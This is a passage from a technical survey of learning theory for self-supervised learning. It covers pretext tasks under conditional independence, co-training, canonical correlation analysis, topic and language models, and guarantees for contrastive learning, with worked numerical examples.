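In the simplest case, the label Y is a single number with variance 1, X₁ = aY + noise, and X₂ = bY + noise. Here a and b are fixed lists of numbers, and the noise has variance 1 in every coordinate. Then f\*(x₁) = aᵀx₁/(1 + ‖a‖²), and ψ is this number times b. A supervised learner that starts from X₁ has to estimate d₁ weights, but the probe only has to estimate one scale factor, because the unlabelled pairs are enough to find a, the only direction in X₁ that is correlated with X₂.

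This is consistent with Mourtada's theorem, which covers only linear targets with unrestricted weights. Here, conditional independence restricts the weights to a k-dimensional space that the learner can compute from the input distribution.

### Why the prediction can be more useful than the thing it predicts

The learner already has X₂ and could use it as a feature. One reason to predict it instead is that X₂ contains variation unrelated to the label, and ψ averages this variation out. In the cat and dog example, the actual patch might be (1, 0), an ear and no tongue, which could come from a photograph of either animal. The prediction (0.62, 0.22) is an average over all the patches that could go with the visible part of the photograph.

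The prediction can also be more accurate about the label than X₂ itself. In the example with two Gaussian clouds, let v₁ have length 2 and v₂ have length 1. The best classifier that sees only X₂ misclassifies 15.9% of examples. A linear classifier on ψ misclassifies 2.3%, because ψ is a function of X₁ and retains X₁'s information about the label. X₂ can therefore be a good pretext target even if it is a poor source of information about the label, as long as its class means differ.

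If we swap the lengths, the error with ψ can't fall below 15.9%, while X₂ alone could reach 2.3%. Using both parts would then be better. Under full conditional independence, P(y | x₁, x₂) is proportional to p_y(x₁) · P(x₂ | y), so the learner can multiply the probability recovered from ψ by the probability of seeing x₂ in each class. But it must also learn the second factor, which may take many more labels if X₂ has many dimensions.

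### When the learner starts from fixed features

The proof assumed that the learner could find the best of all possible functions of x₁. Lee and colleagues also analyze a learner limited to linear functions of D₁ fixed features, φ(x₁). The pretext task is then to predict X₂ from φ(x₁) by linear regression.

The argument hardly changes. With the class again written as a list Y, conditional independence gives E[X₂φᵀ] = M · E[Yφᵀ], and therefore

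ψ(x₁) = M · (the best linear prediction of the class from φ(x₁)).

If M has rank k, a probe on ψ can match the best linear predictor on φ but can't do better, because ψ is linear in φ. The excess risk is at most the approximation error of φ plus a term of order σ²k/n, up to logarithmic factors. This bound requires an additional condition that limits the error of the linear approximation at individual inputs.

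The pretext task's contribution is easier to see in this version. If φ has 1,000 features and there are ten classes, the estimation error with 10,000 labels falls from about 0.1 to about 0.001, as in the earlier least-squares example, while the approximation error of φ stays the same. In the earlier version, the learner also had to find a good nonlinear function, so part of the gain over a linear predictor on the raw input could come from a lower approximation error.

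### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers used one part of an input to learn about another well before the term "self-supervised learning" became common. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted to find the home pages of university courses. They described each web page in two ways, by the words on the page and by the words in links to it, and assumed either description was enough to determine whether the page was a course home page.

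Their main theorem concerns a learner that starts with one weak rule, such as "pages containing the word *handouts* are more likely to be course pages". Suppose 20% of pages are course pages, 10% of pages contain the word, and 60% of those are course pages. Then the word appears on 30% of course pages and 5% of other pages. If the page and the links are conditionally independent given the class, the learner can treat the word as a noisy label for the links. Among pages with a particular set of link words, the fraction containing "handouts" is

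0.05 + 0.25 × P(course page | link words).

This is the formula for ψ again, with class means of 0.3 and 0.05. Blum and Mitchell proved that a learner that can learn from randomly mislabelled examples can reach any desired accuracy, given the weak rule and enough unlabelled data. They required the two mislabelling rates to sum to less than 1. Here the rates are 70% for course pages and 5% for the others, and the condition means that the word must be more common on course pages.

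They also analysed a learner that memorises examples and predicts only when it can deduce the class. If each description has N possible values, all about equally common, a learner that uses only one description needs on the order of N labels. But two pages that share a description must have the same class, so unlabelled pages link the examples into groups, and one label gives the class of every page in its group. In a simple case with two equally common classes, about N log N unlabelled pages are enough to merge each class into a single group, so the number of labels needed no longer depends on N.

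In their experiment, the learner had 12 labelled pages and 776 unlabelled ones. Two classifiers, one for each description, took turns adding their most confident predictions to the training set. Their combined error fell from 11.1% to 5.0%, averaged over five random splits of the data. The 11.1% baseline also used both descriptions, combining them as if they were conditionally independent, which made it fairer than many baselines. The experiment used one small dataset and did not measure how many additional labels would have produced the same improvement.

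Blum and Mitchell wrote that their theorem could be seen as showing why their assumption of conditional independence is "not really so plausible after all", since it lets a learner get so much from so little.

Ando and Zhang (2007) came closer to the modern result in *Two-View Feature Generation Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, proving that the best predictor is a linear combination of a few features constructed from unlabelled data. *Surrogate Learning* (2008) split a two-class problem into predicting one part of the input from the other, which needs no labels, and learning how the predicted part is distributed in each class. So the central idea of the theorem is older than the pretext tasks it now helps to explain. Lee and colleagues applied this idea to tasks such as filling in missing patches, and extended it to parts that are only approximately independent.

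Kakade and Foster (2007), in *Multi-View Regression via Canonical Correlation Analysis*, dropped conditional independence altogether. They assumed instead that the best linear predictor from either part has an expected squared error within ε of the best linear predictor from both. Their method uses *canonical correlation analysis*, which finds matching directions in the two parts and the correlation λᵢ between each pair. The learner then shrinks its estimated weight on direction i by the factor λᵢ. If the average squared label is at most 1 for every input, the expected excess risk, compared with the best linear predictor from the same part, is at most

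4ε + Σᵢ λᵢ²/n.

The sum of the squared correlations acts as the number of features. If 10 of 1,000 directions have a correlation of 0.9 and the other 990 have a correlation of 0.1, the sum is 8.1 + 9.9 = 18. Shrinking the directions with low correlations is safe because they cannot matter much for the label. If one did, the other part of the input would lack that information and would predict the label noticeably worse than the two parts together.

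Neither assumption implies the other. Two photographs of the same scene may each determine the class and also show the same weather, which satisfies Kakade and Foster's assumption but violates conditional independence. In the example with two Gaussian clouds, conditional independence holds exactly. But if v₁ and v₂ both have length 1, the best linear predictor has a squared error of 1/2 using either part alone and 1/3 using both. So ε is 1/6, and the bound is above 2/3, which is worse than the excess risk of 1/2 from always predicting zero.

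*Multi-View Dimensionality Reduction via Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Foster, Kakade and Zhang, 2008) handles this case by replacing the label with an r-dimensional hidden state. Given the hidden state, the two parts and the label must be uncorrelated, and their averages must be linear in it. Each part must also carry some information about every direction of the hidden state. Canonical correlation analysis then finds exactly r directions in each part, and a linear predictor loses no accuracy by using only these. For the Gaussian clouds, r = 1. In general the hidden state can include anything the two parts share, so the number of labels needed grows with r, not k. Predicting from both parts together can require more labels, because when the parts and the hidden state are all discrete, the best predictor is linear in r² features.

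### Two recent extensions

The law of total expectation can also remove the need for labelled examples entirely, under a different independence assumption. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, study systems trained on images with captions, which classify new images by comparing them with text such as "photo of a cat". They consider it unrealistic to assume that an image and its caption are independent given a label as coarse as "cat". In their ideal case, the image and the label are independent given the caption, so that

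E[Y | image] = E[ E[Y | caption] | image ].

The system learns how images relate to captions from unlabelled image-caption pairs, and the text written for each class links captions to labels. Mehta and Harchaoui's error bound includes separate terms for the mismatch between the written text and real captions, and for the information about the label that is in the image but not in the caption.

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, ask how much of a task a given representation preserves. For two equally common classes labelled −1 and +1, they define B as the average squared size of the part of E[Y | x] that is linear in the representation. B is 1 when the input determines the class and the representation preserves it fully, and 0 when the representation has lost the task. If the r features have mean zero, variance 1 and no correlation with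 each other, then a classifier that picks the nearer class average, estimated from n/2 labelled examples per class, has an expected error of at most

(1 − B) + 2(r − B)/n + (1 − B)/(1 − B + nB).

With r = 10, B = 0.95 and 1,000 labels, the bound is 6.8%, of which 5 percentage points remain however many labels there are. Exact conditional independence is the best case for this criterion. Every function of X₂ that X₁ can help predict is then a combination of the class probabilities, so with two classes a single feature can preserve all the information the task needs. When the two parts share other information, the r features may capture that instead of the class. For example, a system trained on face photographs with randomly altered colours might preserve whether a person is smiling but lose their hair colour.

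## When the two parts of the input share more than the label

The two parts of an input are almost never exactly independent given the label. Two halves of a face, for example, also share the lighting, the pose and the person's identity. Lee and colleagues give the example of filling in the front of a building from the rest of the photograph. The missing part depends on the architectural style, the location and the positions of the windows, as well as on the fact that the photograph shows a building.

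Two additions extend the theorem to this case. An unlabeled latent variable Z represents what the two parts share besides the label Y. An error term measures any dependence between the parts that remains given both Y and Z.

### Counting labels with a latent variable

Suppose Z takes c values, such as combinations of lighting and pose, and the two parts are independent given Y and Z together. The earlier proof still works with the pair (Y, Z) in place of Y. If μ_yz is the average of X₂ among inputs with class y and latent value z, then

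ψ(x₁) = Σ_{y,z} P(y, z | x₁) · μ_yz.

If the kc averages are linearly independent, a linear function recovers all kc probabilities from ψ(x₁). Summing these over z, which is also a linear operation, gives the class probabilities, so the best predictor f\* is still linear in ψ and the approximation error is still zero.

But the probe needs more labels. The values of ψ now span kc dimensions, and least squares fits noise in all of them, so r = kc and the estimation error is about σ²kc/n. With ten classes and 20 combinations of lighting and pose, r is 200, so the probe needs 20 times as many labels as it would under exact independence, although the label still has dimension ten. The number of labels needed grows with r, which equals the label dimension k only when the two parts share nothing but the label.

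We can't drop the other 190 dimensions before training the probe, because we need labels to find which directions reveal the class. But the same representation also works for any other task whose label depends on Y and Z, such as estimating the pose, and each of these tasks needs on the order of 200 labels.

Multiplying k by c is the worst case. If the lighting and pose shift the average of X₂ by the same amount in every class, so that μ_yz = a_y + b_z, the averages span at most k + c − 1 dimensions, or 29 in this example. In the Gaussian case, where Z is a list of c numbers, Lee and colleagues' result also gives a sum, on the order of k + c labels.

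### Why the latent variable can't absorb everything

Without some restriction on Z, the assumption would always hold, because Z could be the whole input, and any two parts of an input are independent given the whole input.

The restriction comes from requiring the kc averages to be linearly independent. Each average is a vector with d₂ coordinates, and at most d₂ such vectors can be linearly independent, so kc can't exceed d₂. If there are ten classes and X₂ is a 64 × 64 greyscale patch, d₂ is 4,096 and Z can take at most 409 values. Setting Z equal to X₂ would require a separate value for every possible patch, far more than 409.

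Even below this limit, a more detailed Z can increase r. It can also require the probe to distinguish averages that are close together, which makes errors in ψ matter more. So it may be better to include in Z only the main things the two parts share and treat the rest as error.

### The error terms

Let p̄(x₁) be the list of kc probabilities and M̄ the matrix whose columns are the averages μ_yz. Without any independence assumption,

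ψ(x₁) = M̄p̄(x₁) + e(x₁).

The first part is the best prediction of X₂ by someone who can use x₁ only to guess Y and Z. The second part, e(x₁), is whatever else x₁ reveals about the average of X₂. Lee and colleagues' bound uses three quantities:

- ε_CI² = E‖e(X₁)‖² measures the violation of conditional independence. It is zero if the two parts are independent given Y and Z.
- 1/β is the largest factor by which errors in ψ can grow when the probe converts ψ into class probabilities. If B is the matrix that turns M̄p̄ into f\*, then 1/β is the most that B can lengthen a vector.
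- ε_pre² = E‖ψ̃(X₁) − ψ(X₁)‖² measures how far the representation ψ̃ that the learner actually finds is from the ideal ψ.

When there is no Z, β is the smallest singular value of the matrix of class means. In the earlier example, the class means were (0.8, 0.1) for cats and (0.2, 0.5) for dogs, which gives β ≈ 0.44. Errors in ψ can therefore grow by a factor of up to 2.3.

The main theorem (Theorem 4.2) says that when n is large compared with d₂, the excess risk is, with high probability and up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

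σ²d₂/n + ε_CI²/β² + ε_pre²/β².

The second term comes from applying B to ψ, which gives Bψ = f\* + Be. The probe B therefore differs from f\* by Be, whose average squared length is at most ε_CI²/β². The third term comes from the same calculation with the error in ψ̃.

The first term is the estimation error, with d₂ in place of r. Errors in ψ̃ can point in any direction, so its values no longer stay within r dimensions, and the probe can fit noise in all d₂ dimensions. Lee and colleagues fix this by keeping only the r directions in which ψ̃ varies most, which reduces the first term to σ²r/n. Finding these directions requires no labels, but the learner has to choose r. With d₂ = 4,096 and r = 200, this step makes the first term about 20 times smaller.

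While the representation is fixed, more labels reduce only the first term, so the bound cannot fall below the two ε terms. More unlabelled data can reduce ε_pre, but ε_CI depends on how the learner splits the input and what it predicts, so ε_CI remains even if the learner solves the pretext task perfectly.

This can matter after only a few labels. Suppose half the photographs of each animal, cat or dog, are in focus, and the chance that the hidden patch shows an ear is 0.1 above that animal's average when the visible part is in focus and 0.1 below it when it isn't. Then ε_CI² = 0.01 without a latent variable, and ε_CI²/β² is about 0.05. The estimation error is at most about 1/n here, so it falls below 0.05 after about 20 labels, ignoring constants.

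For classification, Lee and colleagues bound the logistic loss, a standard measure of a classifier's error. The bound is the loss of the best regression predictor plus a term proportional to the square root of the same expression. So if the ε terms are negligible, halving that term requires four times as many labels.

They also analyse a pretext task that can keep the first term at σ²k/n when the parts share more than the label. The learner looks for k functions of X₁ and k functions of X₂ that are as strongly correlated as possible, which is a nonlinear version of canonical correlation analysis. Suppose either part alone is enough to determine the class with an error rate of at most α. The excess risk is then at most of order

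α/(1 − λ) + σ²k/n,

where λ is the kth-largest correlation between the two parts. Telling k classes apart takes k − 1 functions, so λ roughly measures the strongest thing the two parts share besides the class. With α = 0.01, the first term is 0.02 if λ = 0.5, but it is 1 if λ = 0.99, which makes the bound useless. The two halves of a face probably share the lighting almost perfectly, so λ could be very close to 1 for them.

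### Lee and colleagues' experiments

Their simulations used inputs from k equally common classes. Within each class, X₁ had 50 dimensions and was Gaussian around a randomly chosen centre. X₂ had 40 dimensions and was a mixture of X₁, with weight α, and an independent Gaussian with its own centre, with weight 1 − α (α here is a mixing weight, not an error rate). At α = 0 the two parts were conditionally independent, and at α = 1 X₂ was a copy of part of X₁.

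The learner had 4,000 unlabelled pairs and 1,000 labelled examples. Averaged over 30 runs, the mean squared error grew linearly with k and with ε_CI, whether ψ was a linear function or the exact nonlinear solution. In another simulation, with two classes and exact independence, the error fell in proportion to 1/n, and a linear model on ψ consistently beat one on X₁.

The results for k and n match the theory well. The result for ε_CI is harder to interpret because the bound depends on ε_CI² and because changing α also changes the class means, and therefore β. The simulations satisfied most of the theorem's assumptions by construction, so they test the size of the bound but not whether real data meet its conditions.

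In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues estimated the year of portraits from American high school yearbooks, taken between 1905 and 2013. They resized the portraits to 128 by 128 pixels and removed the central 64 by 64, which contained the face. They trained a network to fill in the face from the surrounding rim, using the full training set without its labels. Then they froze the network and fitted a linear model to predict the year from its output, using a smaller number of labelled portraits.

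This worked better than a linear model on the rim or the face. It also worked better than ResNet18, a standard image network with a similar number of parameters, trained from scratch on the rim. With all the labels, ResNet18's estimates were off by 6.89 years on average. Lee and colleagues plot error curves but do not calculate how many labels the method saved. The test shows that the method can help when nobody has enforced conditional independence, even compared with a stronger baseline than a linear model on pixels.

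They also compared estimating the year with predicting gender from the same portraits, using a linear representation. The measure of remaining dependence between the face and the rim was 8.15 given the year and 9.32 given gender. The error was also higher for gender, as the theory predicts. But this compares only two tasks, and one may just be harder than the other.

In their text experiment, they made the two parts of the input independent given the label by pairing reviews at random within each sentiment class. The reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. In a second version, they paired reviews with the same rating on a five-point scale, so the rating acted as a latent variable. X₁ recorded which of 13,848 words one review contained, and X₂ was a 300-dimensional summary of the other.

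The learned representation did better than the word counts in both versions, especially with few labels, and pairing by class worked better than pairing by rating. The second result supports the mechanism, because reviews paired by rating share more information besides the class. But constructing the pairs required the label of every review used for the pretext task, so the method didn't save labels.

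### When the extra information cancels

The ε terms are a limit on the bound, and the actual error can be lower. In the example with focus, only the ear coordinate of ψ changes with focus. A probe can ignore it and use the tongue coordinate alone, which gives

P(cat) = (0.5 − ψ₂)/0.4

exactly. The approximation error is zero, although the bound allows 0.05. Adding focus as a latent variable doesn't explain this, because the four combinations of animal and focus would need four linearly independent averages, and X₂ has only two coordinates. So Lee and colleagues' conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the ear were the only coordinate, the problem would be real, since a change of 0.1 would shift the recovered probability by 0.17.

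Du and Xiang (2024), in *Low-Rank Approximation of Structural Redundancy for Self-Supervised Learning*, found the exact condition for a linear probe to have zero approximation error. Some invertible linear map must change the coordinates of X₂ so that k − 1 of the new coordinates carry the label on average, regardless of x₁, except for deviations that cancel when averaged over the label. The remaining coordinates can depend on x₁ in any way. Du and Xiang call the content of these remaining coordinates *redundancy*, meaning information that helps predict X₂ but not the label.

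One of their examples shows how a probe can remove redundancy. Let f\*(x) = x² and ψ(x) = (−x² + sin x, ½ sin x). Neither coordinate equals x², but twice the second minus the first does.

Redundancy still increases the number of labels needed, because the probe has to learn to cancel it. If s functions of x₁ are enough to describe how the redundancy varies, ψ has at most k − 1 + s independent features, and the excess risk is of order σ²(k − 1 + s)/n. As in the additive and Gaussian cases, the extra information adds to k instead of multiplying it. The number s may be small for a plain background such as sky or grass and large for a cluttered one.

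Real redundancy is unlikely to fit into s functions exactly, so Du and Xiang define ε_s as the average squared error per coordinate of the best approximation that uses s of them. When n is large compared with d₂, the estimation error of least squares is then at most of order

(1 + ε_s)σ²(k − 1 + s)/n + ε_sσ²d₂/n.

With k = 10, s = 20, d₂ = 4,096, n = 10,000 and σ² = 1, the first term is about 0.003. If ε_s is 0.01, the second term is about 0.004. So a small error per coordinate can add more to the total than the label and the main redundancy combined, because there are so many coordinates. Increasing s reduces ε_s but increases the first term.

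Representations often have more features than there are labels, and then least squares has no unique solution. Du and Xiang therefore also analyse ridge regression with penalty λ. The estimation error becomes of order

(1 + ε_s/λ)σ̃²(k − 1 + s)/n,

where σ̃² is the label noise plus some approximation error. The feature count d₂ no longer appears, and the probe needs n to be large only compared with k − 1 + s. With n = 1,000, σ̃² = 1 and the same k, s and ε_s, the estimation error is about 0.03 for λ = 0.1 and 0.3 for λ = 0.001. But a larger λ also adds more error from shrinking the weights.

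In a simulation with three classes, a 10-dimensional X₁ and a 20-dimensional X₂, Du and Xiang compared this kind of self-supervised learning with a network trained to predict the label from X₁. With 300 labels, the advantage of self-supervised learning shrank as s grew and was much smaller at s = 20. With s = 5, the supervised network began to catch up at around 800 labels.

Their image experiments used a different pretext task, predicting whether an image had been rotated by 90 degrees. Pretraining helped the network tell triangles from pairs of touching circles with up to 60 labels, but gave almost no advantage in telling triangles from pentagons. Du and Xiang think this is because a network can determine the orientation of a triangle or a pentagon in the same way, from edges and corners, so it doesn't need to learn features that distinguish them. This is plausible, but they didn't directly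 measure whether the condition held.

They also added background patterns to handwritten digits. Denser dots, which don't reveal how an image has been rotated, reduced the supervised method's accuracy but hardly affected the self-supervised method. Denser dashes, which do reveal the rotation, made the self-supervised method worse. The same pretext task can therefore filter out one detail that is irrelevant to the label and preserve another, depending on whether the detail helps predict the rotation.

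### Topic models

Counting the values of the latent variable can greatly overstate r. Lee and colleagues show this with a *topic model*, a simple model of how documents are generated. Each of k topics has its own probabilities for the V words in the vocabulary. A document has a mixture μ of topics, such as 70% sport and 30% politics. To generate each word, we draw a topic from μ and then draw a word using that topic's probabilities.

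Let X₁ and X₂ be the word frequencies in the first and second halves of a document. The halves are independent given the mixture μ, but there are infinitely many possible mixtures, so counting them would make r infinite.

In fact r is at most k, because the average of X₂ is linear in μ. If the columns of the V × k matrix A are the topics' word probabilities, then E[X₂ | μ] = Aμ, and therefore

ψ(x₁) = A · E[μ | x₁].

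Suppose the average label for a document is a weighted sum wᵀμ of its topic proportions. The best prediction from the first half is f\*(x₁) = wᵀE[μ | x₁]. If the columns of A are linearly independent, we can recover E[μ | x₁] from ψ, so f\* is linear in ψ and the probe needs on the order of k labels. With 10,000 words and 50 topics, that is about 200 times fewer than an unrestricted linear predictor on word frequencies would need.

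The result depends on the label being linear in the mixture. Suppose the task is instead to decide whether a document is more than 80% sport. The first half of one document might make it certain that the document is 70% sport, while the first half of another might leave 40% and 100% equally likely. ψ is the same for both documents, but the probability of being more than 80% sport is 0 for one and 0.5 for the other.

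Topics with similar vocabularies also need a more accurate representation. Converting ψ into a prediction can multiply its errors by up to ‖w‖ divided by the smallest singular value of A, which is small when two topics use nearly the same words. (Lee and colleagues' bound has an additional factor that depends on how unevenly the topics occur, but inverting A directly shows that it isn't needed.)

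### Language models

Unlike topic models, language models take the order of words into account. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) studies models that predict the next word of a text. It starts from the idea that we can often turn a classification task into a question about the next word. To decide whether a film review is positive, we could compare the probabilities that ":)" and ":(" come next, or add the words "This movie is" and compare the probabilities of "good" and "boring". Either way, the answer is a linear function of the next-word probabilities.

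Saunshi and colleagues call a task *natural* if some linear classifier on the true next-word probabilities, with no weight larger than B, has a small loss τ. They then consider an imperfect language model whose cross-entropy, the standard training loss for next-word prediction, is within ε of the minimum. They prove that some linear classifier on this model's probabilities has a loss of at most

τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

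Here γ measures how well the training text covers the task. It is 1 if the task's texts have the same distribution as the training text, and about 0.001 if they make up a thousandth of it.

In the proof, replacing the true probabilities p\* with the model's probabilities p changes the score of a classifier with weights of at most B by at most B‖p − p\*‖₁, where the norm is the sum of the absolute differences over all words. By Pinsker's inequality, the square of this sum is at most twice the excess cross-entropy for that text. The average excess over the training text is ε, and dividing by γ covers the case where the model makes all its errors on the task's texts.

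The bound also suggests why adding words like "This movie is" helps. If the informative words rarely come next, the classifier needs large weights to get a clear score from them. With γ = 1, limiting the second term to 0.1 requires ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷ when B = 100, but only 2 × 10⁻⁴ when B = 5. So making the informative words more likely can keep this term just as small with a much less accurate language model.

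This theorem proves that a good linear classifier exists, but it doesn't establish how many labelled examples a learner needs to find it, so it doesn't prove that the task needs fewer labels. The least-squares formula suggests that this number is proportional to the number of independent features, which could be the vocabulary size or the network width rather than k.

Saunshi and colleagues found that far fewer features can be enough. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to sort news articles into four subjects. The table gives the accuracy they got by training linear classifiers on different features and by adjusting the whole model.

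| Features | Film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 features of the model | 87.5% | 90.7% |
| Probabilities of up to 30 relevant words | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7% | 75.4% |
| 768 random combinations of word probabilities | 67.5% | 58.5% |
| Whole model adjusted with the labels | 91.4% | 94.5% |

The 30 relevant words did much better than 768 random combinations, so a small part of the next-word distribution contains much of what these tasks need. But choosing those words required knowing the task. The film-review classifiers were trained on about 6,900 labelled sentences, and the comparison didn't vary the number of labels.

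Wei, Xie and Ma (2021), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, proved that a linear classifier is enough, instead of assuming it, by using a more specific model of text, a *hidden Markov model*. In this model, a hidden state changes at random from one word to the next, and each word depends only on the current state. A linear classifier determines the label from the probabilities of the initial state given the text.

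The pretext task is to predict a missing word from the others. Given the hidden state at its position, the missing word is independent of the rest of the text, so

(probabilities of the missing word) = W · (probabilities of the hidden state),

where the columns of W are the word probabilities for each state. This is the same argument as Lee and colleagues', with the hidden state in place of the label. If the columns of W are linearly independent, a linear function recovers the state probabilities, and another linear function then gives the label.

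This requires at least as many words as hidden states, but Wei and colleagues expect realistic models of language to have more hidden states than words. They therefore also analysed *prompt tuning*, which adds a trainable vector to the start of the input and leaves the language model unchanged. A suitable vector can rule out hidden states that don't matter for the task. The columns of W then need to be linearly independent only for the states that matter, though the result also requires a technical condition on how the states change.

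Like Saunshi and colleagues, they prove that a good classifier exists, but not that it can be found with few labels. If we apply the least-squares formula to their linear classifier, the number of labels needed depends on the number of hidden states, even though the label has only two classes. Prompt tuning may reduce the number of states that matter, but finding the prompt also takes labels.

Their simulations used a vocabulary of 10 words and between 4 and 30 hidden states, with labels that depended on up to six of the states. Prompt tuning was more accurate than a linear classifier alone for every number of hidden states, and it helped most when there were more states than words. They also added a memory to the model of text, which is a hidden variable that stays the same throughout a passage, such as its subject. A classifier that could choose which positions to use then reached nearly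 100% accuracy, because it could ignore the positions that revealed little about the memory.

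## Contrastive learning and data augmentation

In contrastive learning, the learner learns which inputs belong together, rather than predicting a missing part of the input as in the pretext tasks so far. It makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping, flipping, blurring or recolouring it. These alterations are called *augmentations*. The learner then trains a network f to give similar features to two copies of the same photograph, called a *positive pair*, and dissimilar features to copies of two random photographs, called a *negative pair*.

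SimCLR, a popular version, compares a copy x with its partner x⁺ and with copies x₁⁻, x₂⁻, … of other photographs. The loss is

−log [ exp(f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)) / (exp(f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)ᵀf(xᵢ⁻))) ],

which is small when f(x) has a larger inner product with f(x⁺) than with any of the others. Without the negative pairs, a network could match every partner perfectly by giving all photographs the same features. Esser and colleagues distinguish contrastive methods from non-contrastive ones such as VICReg, which only pull partners together and need some other way to rule out constant features.

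Lee and colleagues' theorem is of little use for contrastive learning, which needs its own guarantees. If X₁ and X₂ are two lightly altered copies of a photograph, the best prediction of X₂ from X₁ is close to X₁ itself, so the representation keeps nearly all of the input.

### Pairs that share only a class

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) gave an early guarantee in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*. They assume that a positive pair is two independent draws from the same *latent class*, such as "dog", and that the downstream task is to tell some of these classes apart. This is again conditional independence, but given the latent class instead of the label.

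With one negative example, their loss is ℓ(f(x)ᵀ(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻))), where ℓ(v) = max(0, 1 − v). We can think of f(x⁺) − f(x⁻) as the weights of a linear classifier that assigns x to the class of x⁺ or the class of x⁻. This classifier is noisy because it relies on a single example of each class. Replacing f(x⁺) and f(x⁻) with the average features of their classes can't increase the average loss, because ℓ is convex (Jensen's inequality). A low contrastive loss therefore guarantees that the class averages make a good classifier.

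One complication is that the negative example sometimes comes from the same class as x. If this happens with probability τ, the two averages coincide in those cases and the loss is at least 1. The final bound is

(loss of the class-average classifier) ≤ (contrastive loss − τ)/(1 − τ),

averaged over random pairs of classes. With ten equally common classes, τ is 0.1, so a contrastive loss of 0.3 guarantees a classification loss of at most 0.22.

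The learner then needs labels only to estimate the class averages. Arora and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A classifier based on averages from five labelled photographs per class distinguished two random classes with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 92.0% using all the labels. On the full 100-way task, five labels per class gave only 25.0% accuracy, compared with 36.9% for a linear classifier trained on all the labels.

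With a tenth of the labels, the contrastive features also beat a network trained from scratch by almost 4 points on the 100-way task. But Arora and colleagues drew each positive pair from the same labelled class, so the pretext task used the labels too. The experiment therefore tests the theorem under the theorem's own assumption and doesn't measure how much contrastive learning reduces the number of labels needed.

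Even under this assumption, contrastive learning can reject a perfect representation. Suppose the features of one class are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and those of the other are (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), all equally common. The first coordinate separates the classes perfectly, but the second dominates the inner products, and the average contrastive loss is 4.75. Mapping every input to zero gives a loss of 1, so a learner limited to these two representations would choose the zero map, which cannot separate the classes. Arora and colleagues give examples of this kind to show why their bound needs features that vary little within each class.

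The assumption is doubtful for augmentations. Two crops of one photograph of a dog share the breed, the lighting and the carpet, while two random photographs of dogs don't. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) argues that the assumption is still plausible if the latent classes are fine-grained, such as a specific type of car. But there are more classes when they are finer, so the representation needs more features and the probe needs more labels, as in the earlier calculation with lighting and pose.

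### Copies that are redundant

Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, assume instead that either copy predicts the label nearly as well as both together. Let

ε₁ = E[(E[Y | X₁] − E[Y | X₁, X₂])²],

and define ε₂ in the same way with X₂ as the single copy. Kakade and Foster made a similar assumption about linear predictors, but here the predictors can be nonlinear.

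When both numbers are small, it is safe to predict the label in two stages, first from X₁ to X₂ and then from X₂ to Y:

μ(x₁) = E[ E[Y | X₂] | X₁ = x₁ ].

The mean squared difference between μ(X₁) and the best prediction from both copies is at most (√ε₁ + √ε₂)². Replacing E[Y | X₂] inside μ with E[Y | X₁, X₂] turns μ(X₁) into E[Y | X₁]. Averaging can't enlarge a root-mean-square difference, so this replacement changes μ(X₁) by at most √ε₂ in root mean square, and E[Y | X₁] differs from the best prediction by √ε₁ in the same measure. If both copies have ε = 0.01, the mean squared difference is at most 0.04.

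The first stage needs no labels, and contrastive learning supplies it. Suppose we train a classifier to tell real pairs from mismatched ones, with equal numbers of each. The best possible odds that a pair is real are

g(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁, x₂) / (p(x₁)p(x₂)).

The two-stage prediction μ(x₁) is the average of E[Y | x₂] · g(x₁, x₂) over random copies x₂, so it is linear in the values of g. Tosh and colleagues therefore pick M random copies as *landmarks* and use the value of g between x₁ and each landmark as a feature. The squared error from using a finite number of landmarks shrinks as 1/M.

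More landmarks also give the probe more weights to fit. With M landmarks, n labels and all constants equal to 1, the total excess risk of least squares is about 1/M + M/n, which is smallest when M = √n. For 10,000 labels, this gives 100 landmarks and a risk of 0.02, far worse than a rate of 1/n with a small constant. If the two copies are independent given a hidden variable with c values, the landmark features span at most c dimensions, however many landmarks there are, and the estimation error is only about σ²c/n.

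Redundancy is a plausible assumption for augmentations, because a crop usually still shows the photograph's subject. A small c is harder to justify, because the only variable that obviously makes two augmented copies of a photograph independent is the original photograph, which has as many values as there are photographs.

### The augmentation graph

In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) make this objection to the earlier theories and do without a hidden variable. Their graph has a point for every altered photograph that could occur, including those outside the training set. The link between x and x′ has weight w(x, x′), the probability that a random photograph yields x and x′ as its two copies. The total weight of the links at x is w(x).

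Two very different images of French bulldogs may have no altered copy in common, but a chain of intermediate bulldog images can connect them. If a random walk along such chains spreads across the bulldog images before it moves to another class, its start and end are roughly independent given the class, even though neighbouring steps are strongly dependent. The guarantee needs only this weaker independence between start and end.

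The *spectral contrastive loss* is

L(f) = −2E[f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)ᵀf(x⁻))²].

Its first term pulls partners together, and its second pushes the inner products of random pairs towards zero. Let A be the matrix with entries w(x, x′)/√(w(x)w(x′)), and let F be the matrix whose rows are √w(x) · f(x). Expanding the square shows that

Σ (A − FFᵀ)² = L(f) + a constant,

where the sum runs over all entries. Training therefore looks for the best approximation to A that r features can provide. By a classical theorem on matrices, this approximation uses the r eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. The features of x are its entries in those eigenvectors, up to changes that a linear classifier can undo. Equivalently, f(x)ᵀf(x′) is the best rank-r approximation to Tosh and colleagues' g.

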